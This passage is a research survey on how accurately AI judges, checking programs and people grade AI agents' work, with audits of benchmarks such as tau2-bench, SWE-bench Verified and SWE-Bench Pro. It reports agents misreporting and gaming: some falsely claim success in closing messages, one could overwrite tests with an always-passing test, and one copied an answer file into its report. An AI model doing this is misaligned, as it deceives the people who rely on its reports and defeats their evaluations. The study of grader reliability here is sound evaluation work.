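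A low $\rho$ is still a useful warning that a judge's scores can't separate the samples it graded. It can also help us compare judges on identical samples, since the spread of quality is then the same for each judge. GPT-4o had a $\rho$ of 0.84 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 0.67 when they graded the same answers for helpfulness. But with one fixed threshold for every task, a judge can fail just because the samples are easy and uniform.

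A high $\rho$ does not guarantee validity, because the hidden quality $\theta$ is only what the judge's scores have in common across the prompts. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second stage that compares judges with people. The image judges had a $\rho$ of at least 0.80, but the correlation between their scores and human scores was close to zero.

### What to report

Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a deployed judge:

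1. The number of criteria and responses, how widely the correct scores spread and how strongly the criteria correlate.
2. Every coefficient next to its value on the gold labels, so that readers can see what a flawless grader would have scored on the same work.
3. $\Phi(\lambda)$ under the name of a dependability coefficient, without any comparison to an accuracy.
4. The false-accept and false-reject rates against gold labels, overall and for each criterion, with confidence intervals.

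Only the error rates in the fourth line describe the judge directly, and they can also show a team what to fix. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist statements accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. Statistical methods for correcting a judge's overall pass rate also require these two rates. The rates are incomplete if they leave out cases in which the judge gave no usable output. At a pass mark of five statements, Zhu's judge was right on 92.8% of the 180 answers for which it gave a usable output, but on only 79.5% of all 210 if each unusable output counts as an error.

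Estimating the error rates requires gold labels, especially for failed runs. In the refund example, the shop checked 100 runs, but its estimate of the false-accept rate uses only the 20 that failed. The judge accepted 12 of those 20, which gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. To narrow the interval, the shop has to find and label more failed refunds, which become rarer as the agent improves.

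## Judges compared with programs and people on the same agent tasks

A grader's measured error rates depend on which runs it grades, so the fairest comparison gives every grader the same runs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with agents that serve customers, browse the web, or operate computers and phones. Most of them used people's verdicts as the gold labels, so they tested the checking programs as well as the AI judges.

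### Customer service

Im ran two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each agent tried each task 12 times, for 2,160 runs in total. Some runs included automatic safeguards that reviewed changes to the database. The benchmark's program compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read the transcript, including the tool calls, but did not have the answer key or the company's policy.

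The judge graded every run twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's grading program on only 56.2% of the runs, while a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the program failed, but failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the program passed.

These figures don't show which grader was wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed fairly well on whether the request was handled correctly (a kappa of 0.69), less on the database decision (0.48) and poorly on policy (0.31, even after clarifying the criterion and judging again). They settled the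 remaining disagreements in a meeting, and Im weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160.

Im also tested a minimal program that knows one fact about each task, namely whether it calls for any change to the database, and checks whether a change occurred. The table shows how the graders did on the question of whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Im reports errors as shares of all runs. Dividing them by the weighted share of runs that failed (43%) or succeeded (57%) gives approximate error rates:

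| Grader | Agreement with people | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's program | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Minimal program | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 92% | 3% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 62% | 88% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 |

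The benchmark's program was the best of these graders, but it rejected about a fifth of the runs that people considered successful. The GPT-4.1-mini judge passed almost every run, so its verdicts were weak evidence of whether a run had succeeded.

The last column counts runs in which the agent made a change that it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation against the rules. The minimal program's score there is perfect by definition. Im counted a forbidden change when people found the database decision wrong and the agent had made a change on a task that called for none, and the minimal program checks exactly that second condition. A wider group of 53 runs, which includes every wrong decision about the database, is a fairer test. The benchmark's program caught 40 of them, the minimal program 24 and the GPT-4.1-mini judge 8. In most of the runs that the minimal program missed,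 the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

Missing information doesn't explain the small judge's leniency. Im had shortened long transcripts, so the judge graded the 120 runs again from the full text. It still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, and it passed all 11 when it also had the policy.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable reasoning model, was much better without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had approved on all three questions. The policy left one judge as lenient as before and made another far too strict, so developers can't assume that more context improves a judge.

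There are few forbidden changes, and all the judges came from one company. Im's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also uncertain, as its agreement with people could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points below the minimal program's to 8 points above it.

### Confident endings

The conversations in Im's study often ended politely even when the agent had done the wrong thing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined whether such endings mislead judges, using 9,876 runs from the public tau2-bench leaderboard by agents from eight model families. The benchmark's program marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had done the work, which Advani calls *false success*. False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can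 check the result independently.

Advani asked five judges whether the agent had completed its task, on a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result across five prompts was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Advani gave three of the judges the benchmark's full specification of the task, the best result was 0.63. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

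Two observations support the idea that confident language is part of the problem. Four of the five judges improved when Advani removed the agent's closing message, although none gained more than 0.08. The judges also rated runs clearly lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that relied only on the outcome would have rated them about equally.

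Some of Advani's other comparisons are unfair to the judges. Advani reports that a team able to review only 10% of its runs would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. But the precision figures published with these results imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would have found only about 22% of the false successes.

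Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which coding agents record in a database whether they succeeded. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54. But every run in that test had failed, and the judges were scored on telling false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. A judge asked whether the agent had completed its task would have scored 0.5 by correctly answering no every time, so the result isn't evidence that judges accept failed work.

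The classifier isn't a general replacement for a judge either. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7, so a company would need labelled runs from its own domain to use such a classifier. About half of the runs the classifier flagged were also false alarms.

### Desktop applications

A transcript of a customer-service run contains the database calls, but an agent that works through a screen leaves mostly screenshots, and the decisive detail may be tiny or hidden. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications. Each task has a program that reads the application's state directly, for example from saved files or a browser's debugging interface.

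In a comparison on 120 completed runs, the grading program agreed with human verdicts on 113 and the AI judge on 95. The judge was fairly careful. It used the record of actions to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence, examined the screenshots from those steps, and could ask for more.

On single checklist items, the program and the judge were much closer, with 97.3% and 92.2% agreement respectively. Tasks averaged about seven items and a run passed only if every item did, so small error rates on items added up to larger ones on runs. Wei and colleagues don't divide the judge's errors into false accepts and false rejects, but they mostly describe agent mistakes that a judge would miss, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

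Part of the program's lead over the judge came from debugging. Its first version agreed with people on 85.2% of the comparison runs, about six points more than the judge. Wei and colleagues then ran 450 simple tasks and used a model to look for program verdicts that seemed wrong. The program and the model disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of those 76 errors, which raised the program's agreement with people to 94.1%. The model's verdicts were therefore good enough to find bugs in the program, even though the finished program graded better.

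The choice of tasks also favours programs. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because no program could fully check them. For instance, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may be unable to check whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes.

### Thirty judges of phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on a larger scale, using 931 runs by four phone agents. The runs covered 59 apps and used tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four people labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers made 30 judges by pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models.

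The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best judge used the simplest method, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model. It was given the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots in order. More elaborate methods weren't consistently better, and none was significantly more accurate than the simple one when both used the same model.

Whether the errors were mostly false rejects or false accepts depended on the model. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods had graded wrongly. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false rejects, often because the judge focused too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false accepts. That model often overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted work that was only partly done.

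A team can trade false accepts against false rejects by changing how many votes a run needs to pass. Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of all six methods with GPT-5-mini. When a run needed three votes, the false-accept rate was about 12% and the false-reject rate about 7%. Requiring five votes lowered the false-accept rate to about 4% but raised the false-reject rate to about 33%. The stricter rule could suit a gate if someone reviews the rejected work.

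The best judge was good enough to rank agents. Across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, its ranking by success rate correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. The weaker judges changed some agents' ranks by up to 13 places.

Wang and colleagues also used four graders as the source of reward in training. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small phone agent, on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark with its own checking program. One version got its reward from that program and the other three from judges. The first two columns of numbers below give each grader's errors on the 205 human-labelled AndroidWorld runs, worked out from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

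| Source of reward | False accepts, of 127 failures | False rejects, of 78 successes | Trained agent's success, easy tasks | Trained agent's success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 1 | 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18 | 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The agent trained with the program did best, but it had an advantage because the same program graded the final test. The agents trained with the three judges didn't have this advantage, and the best of them was trained with the most accurate judge.

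GPT-5.2 and Qwen made 23 errors each, but Qwen made far more false accepts and trained a weaker agent. This fits the worry that false accepts do more damage in training than false rejects because they reward failure directly. The evidence is thin, though, because this comparison uses the best version of each agent saved during training, and the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. GPT-5-mini also made more false accepts than GPT-5.2 but trained a better agent.

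### The Universal Verifier

The strongest case for judges comes from the Universal Verifier, a judge for web-browsing agents that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft. They read many of its wrong verdicts and changed the design 32 times over three weeks. They attribute its performance to four principles.

The first concerns the rubric, which a model writes from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. Earlier versions wrote and applied the rubric in one step, and they tended to tailor the criteria to the agent's behaviour. The criteria must cover only what the user asked for and must not overlap. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by one of the artists on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, which the user had not requested, so the judge wrongly failed the run. The researchers informally estimate that better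 rubrics accounted for about half of the total gain in kappa.

The second principle keeps the process score, for how well the agent worked, separate from the outcome verdict. Under the third, the agent loses process points for choosing the wrong product or giving up too early, but not for a sold-out item. It also loses points only once for each mistake. Asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, one agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly, though the outcome was still wrong.

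The fourth principle is about evidence. A long run has too many screenshots for a model to examine well at once, and the last few may not show the important moment. The verifier scores every screenshot's relevance to every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. It grades the agent's claims with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that nothing on the screen supports. In one typical run with 47 screenshots, this took 65 model calls.

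Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They compared it with the judges from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks for web agents. The second of these judges is called WebJudge. The researchers ran both with their original models and again with GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier:

| Judge and model | False accepts, in-house | False accepts, outside | False rejects, in-house | False rejects, outside |
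|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

With GPT-5.2, the older judges accepted far fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier still had clearly the lowest false-accept rates, so its lead over the older judges' original versions reflects both a newer model and a better design. The in-house results somewhat overstate its accuracy because the researchers used those runs to develop it, so the outside runs are the better test.

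It also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets. That may be acceptable when the judge is used as a gate, since it lets so few failures through. But it would make the judge a poor choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but on the outside runs this was true only for labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with people was 0.58 on those labels, and the kappa between two people was between 0.53 and 0.57. On the labels annotators gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between people, and its false-reject rate was 62%.

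The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were surely corrections. For example, one annotator had approved a run in which the agent was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, but the verifier found a cheaper one in the same search results. People may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation, and this design can't distinguish deference from correction. Planting known faults in the work avoids this problem because the correct verdict is fixed in advance.

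The claim that the verifier matches people is uncertain, but the evidence for its low false-accept rate is stronger. That rate was about 5% against the annotators' first labels and 4% against their revised ones. The outside false-reject rate is less precise, because the figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded under the revised labels.

A stricter judge can change a benchmark's results substantially. Rosset and colleagues regraded two agents on three web benchmarks with the verifier. On WebVoyager, the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 fell from 90.6% under the benchmark's own judge to 71.0% under the verifier, and the smaller Fara-7B fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The GPT-5 agent stayed ahead on all three benchmarks, so a team that only needed to choose between the two would have made the same choice with either grader. But a team that required a 70% success rate on WebVoyager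 would have accepted Fara-7B under the benchmark's judge and rejected it under the verifier.

### Mistakes by programs and people

Programs tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting successful work. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents and used them to test 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Im notes that the rule-based checks under-reported the agents' success. AndroidWorld's program similarly made ten false rejects and one false accept. A program that expects one result can reject a valid alternative, and faulty tests cause similar errors in coding benchmarks.

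None of the 12 judges did well either. Rosset and colleagues report that no judge's precision exceeded 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed.

A program that checks only the end state can also pass bad work. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that 8% to 17% of agents' database changes in tau2-bench's airline tasks broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Advani cites a much higher estimate by Cao and colleagues (2026), who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes on tau-bench. They relied partly on model judges, so some of those violations may be the judges' mistakes.

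Some of the human labels may also be wrong. One of Rosset and colleagues' experts re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If such labels are common, some of the false rejects counted against judges were correct.

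### Access, criteria and difficulty

A judge can check only the evidence it receives. In one of Im's safeguards, a model reviewed each database change that an agent proposed, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the status of the customer's order began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the status. Wang and colleagues tested their simple judge with either the last screenshot or up to 48. The additional screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

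Screenshots and transcripts are only indirect evidence of the environment's state. *AJ-Bench* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can query the environment themselves, on tasks involving search, data systems and desktop applications. But access to information isn't enough by itself, since the small judge in Im's study had the full transcript and the policy and still passed every forbidden change.

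Narrow criteria seem to help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately from the rest of the grading process. In its benchmark, RuVerBench, a judge receives one piece of an agent's work and one criterion, and decides whether the work meets it. People labelled all 2,458 pairs, and the researchers removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence provided. They scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50.

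On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7, about the same as individual human annotators, who averaged 94.5. These results are much better than those of Im's judges, which had to give a single verdict on a whole run. But the two studies used different tasks and models. Peng and colleagues had also already removed the unclear criteria, and in practice someone has to write criteria that clear.

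Dividing a task into parts doesn't always help. One method Wang and colleagues tested had a model list the necessary sub-goals and then check each one. With GPT-5-mini, it was 78.1% accurate, compared with 90.8% for simply asking for a single verdict. A badly chosen sub-goal or a single mistaken check can lead the judge to reject a good run. This may be why Rosset and colleagues gained so much from improving their rubrics.

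Judges also get worse as the work gets longer and more complex. In RuVerBench, research reports average about 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while records of coding agents average about 49,000 and contain failed attempts, repairs and changes of state. The median judge's score fell almost 11 points, from 90.0 on reports to 79.3 on coding records, while people's score fell 4 points, to 90.5. The best judge on the coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Qwen3.5-27B scored close to the median on reports but only 74.0 on coding records. A team that tests a small judge on short work can therefore overestimate how well it will grade long work.

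The weak points also differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on coding criteria about the requested result, but 72.1 on criteria about the agent's tool use. A judge may have to inspect every call in the record to check a rule about tools, whereas evidence of the result is often in one place.

A reference answer appears to slow the decline. Im cites work by Verma and colleagues (2026) on agents' tool calls, in which the judges' agreement with the correct verdicts fell 1.5 times faster when they had no reference annotation. Writing a full reference for every task takes a lot of work, but a partial one may take little. An online shop could specify, for each type of request, whether the database should change. Using only that fact, Im's minimal program agreed with people more often than the small judge did, though it still passed about half of the failed runs because it couldn't tell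 whether the change was the right one.

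## Audits of the programs that serve as oracles

Programs usually graded agents better than AI judges did in the comparisons with human labels, but the programs also made mistakes. Most benchmark scores come from a program alone, with no human labels to reveal those mistakes. Several teams have therefore audited the programs by reading their code, running deliberately wrong work through them, or having experts regrade work the programs had already graded.

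### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A program's main advantage over an AI judge is that it gives the same verdict each time, but this means it also repeats its mistakes. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a networked game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions and reproduced every verdict. This shows only that the program is consistent. An independent review also upheld every verdict, which is stronger evidence that the program grades correctly.

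Some programs give different verdicts when they are run again. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran the tests for 140 coding tasks three times, and the verdicts on two tasks changed between runs.

A program that is too strict produces false rejects, and one that is too loose produces false accepts. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) also raises the concern that false accepts reward failed work during training, but it did not measure the effect.

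SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, has both faults. Each of its 500 tasks gives the agent a bug report or feature request from a real software project. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The grading program runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix, along with older tests that should still pass. Software engineers screened the tasks for unfair tests before the benchmark's release.

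OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

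OpenAI picked hard tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. They had a model write wrong but plausible patches for the same benchmark, and then write new tests to catch the ones that passed. Leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

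Strengthening the tests also made some of them too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 sets of tests, found that 53 required details specific to the reference patch, and corrected those by hand. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still reject about 15% of the patches.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a test is too lenient or too strict. The task was to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The original tests tried only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues consider those patches wrong. But their summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone else could argue that the new test is too strict. To settle such a dispute, people have to agree on what the task required.

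### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the best pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

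- AI agents inspected each project's code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task. This review found 249 broken tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It sorts the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
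|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce | Reasonable patches fail |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| Instructions mislead the agent or contradict the tests | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts nearly everything produces few failures. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no closer review.

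An earlier audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks did find many loose tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post by someone who used Anthropic's Claude to examine the tasks, describes tests that barely check the requested feature. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests came from a version of the software in which a bug made "is not one of" work like "is one of", so a correct patch fails them.

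Datacurve, which makes the benchmark DeepSWE, used an AI judge to check the tests in DeepSWE and its rival, SWE-Bench Pro. It ran agents on 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had the judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, while DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. These figures treat the judge as correct, so any mistake it made counts against the tests. Datacurve also had an interest in the outcome.

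Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in DeepSWE that these low rates don't show. On 36 of 106 tasks, they could delete a block of changes from the reference patch and still get full marks. Both results could be right, because agents may rarely submit patches with that kind of gap. But the error rate could be higher for future agents that make different mistakes.

AI models did much of the work in all three audits of SWE-Bench Pro. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, measured how well models audit benchmarks. They gave five models the instructions, reference solution, grading script and software set-up for each task. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the method found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions asked for drugs as chemical codes, but its grading script searched for their names.

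Tu and colleagues also tested the models on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently identified 24 problems. The best model found 13 of them and the five models together found 20, for less than $15 in total. But the models also raised many points that didn't match the experts' changes. The researchers reviewed 272 of these and considered 24 to be strong candidates, which came down to five separate problems. Models are a cheap way to find possible faults in a grader, but someone still has to check which ones are real.

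### Patches that pass the tests but wouldn't be merged

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to include, also care about how the code is written. In research from March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, without being told which changes were written by AI.

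The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already accepted all of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that the human fixes would score 100%. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

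Some of the patches in that half failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't measure, so the tests weren't wrong about the whole half. All of these patches count as false accepts if a team uses the tests to decide what to merge, but the complaints about style don't matter if it only wants to know whether the bug is gone.

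The results also have limits. The three projects cover only 95 of the 500 tasks, and the newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human developer would normally do. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

The researchers also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. They checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one task. This suggests that false rejections are much rarer than OpenAI's audit might lead us to expect. However, the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed.

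### One wrong number

Office work such as reports and spreadsheets usually has no tests to borrow, so someone has to write the checking program from scratch. For the Scale AI report *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 603 of these programs. All 603 passed a common check done before such programs are used, which is that they give full marks to the reference answers.

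The team then took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document, the kind of error that would make a financial report useless. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error on one item, but that item had so little weight in the average that the total score dropped by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

The 25 programs need to check the important number, while the 13 already check it but need a rule that fails the whole document when that number is wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend such a rule for core facts, with partial credit for the rest. They also recommend that anyone adopting a new checking program first test it on a correct answer altered in this way.

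Accepting the reference answer is weak evidence that a checking program is correct, because a program that accepts everything would also pass this test. The test also can't reveal an error in the reference itself. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes building a benchmark for reviving old software, reports 28 faults in its checking programs, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the benchmark's developers had first blamed the model. One fault became apparent when three models produced the same currency figures, all different from the reference, which used a scale factor that the instructions never defined.

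Coding agents that have no reference answer tend to write checking programs that reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had agents write checking programs for computer tasks in Terminal-Bench using only the task and its starting files. In nine of ten set-ups, the programs accepted fewer than half of the correct reference solutions, partly because some agents never delivered a working program.

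Scale sells training data and evaluation services, and its report recommends the same mix of programs, judges and human experts that the company uses. The altered documents are still useful evidence, because anyone can see that a program should reject a document with a wrong headline number. But the test used programs written by models, with one alteration per task, so it doesn't show that carefully written programs would do as badly.

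### Ten popular benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found similar faults across the field. They distinguish two requirements. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade shows that the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. They applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which breaks these requirements into specific checks, to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

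Some of the faults were large:

- In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the agent can't properly do, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing at all passes. Its 38% success rate was higher than that of an agent based on GPT-4o.
- In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes, and score 100% without completing any task.
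- In the browser tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. One agent's score on those browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low as a result.

The newer tau2-bench still has some of the same problems. Zhang and colleagues started with the correct actions for 146 of its airline and banking tasks, then removed a step or slightly changed a value to create work that should fail. On 33 tasks, the program accepted at least one of these altered versions and caught only about half of them on average. On another 24 tasks, doing nothing passed the database check, and 23 of those had no other check. The program worked correctly on the remaining 89.

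Zhang and colleagues found no tau2-bench task where the benchmark's program rejected a correct variation, but Im found that the program rejected about a fifth of the runs that people considered successful. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues only tried variations that added harmless steps, such as an extra database lookup, while real agents satisfy customers in less predictable ways.

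An audit's findings depend heavily on which runs it examines. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 10.7% were actually successes and another 4.7% failed because the task itself was broken. This fits the evidence from AgentRewardBench that rule-based checks are often too strict. But because all 150 runs had been marked as failures, the review couldn't have found a false accept. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, which left out any correct patches the original tests had rejected.

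### Faults that a judge could catch

A judge could correct many of the overly strict checks. It can recognize that a function does the right thing under another name, or that an answer is correct in different words. Dong and colleagues had two AI models review the 150 failed runs. One model identified 14 as wrongly failed, and the other identified 10. Without the screenshots, those numbers fell to 8 and 6.

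A judge could also catch some of the bad work that loose programs accept, if the problem is visible. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that checked a medical statistics script by searching its text for five patterns. The program passed a script that had replaced patients' survival times with random numbers, which a judge that read the code would probably notice. Shi and colleagues saw an agent open the answer file and copy it into its report. The report looked perfect, but the trajectory showed the copying.

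A judge is likely to share a program's faults when they come from the task or the reference answer. If the reference contains a wrong figure, a judge that compares the work with it will reject the right figure. If the instructions are unclear, the judge has to guess what they mean, as the agent did. Judges can also reward agents that do nothing. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, uses a judge for some grading, and Zhu and colleagues found that this judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

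Missing evidence affects both kinds of grader. Scale's judge gave a perfect financial memo only half marks when it received the text and tables but not the charts. It marked the items about the charts as correct while acknowledging that it couldn't check them, so the memo must have lost marks elsewhere. After another model processed the charts for it, the judge gave the same memo 0.98 and noticed that a chart in a different memo showed a loss as a gain.

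Judges also make mistakes that a program would not. When Scale's judge graded three identical pieces of work, it gave scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses one judge for all 500 tasks. The judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, a rule that a program could apply exactly with one line of code. But the judge rejected numbers that were 4% off in 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off in 40.

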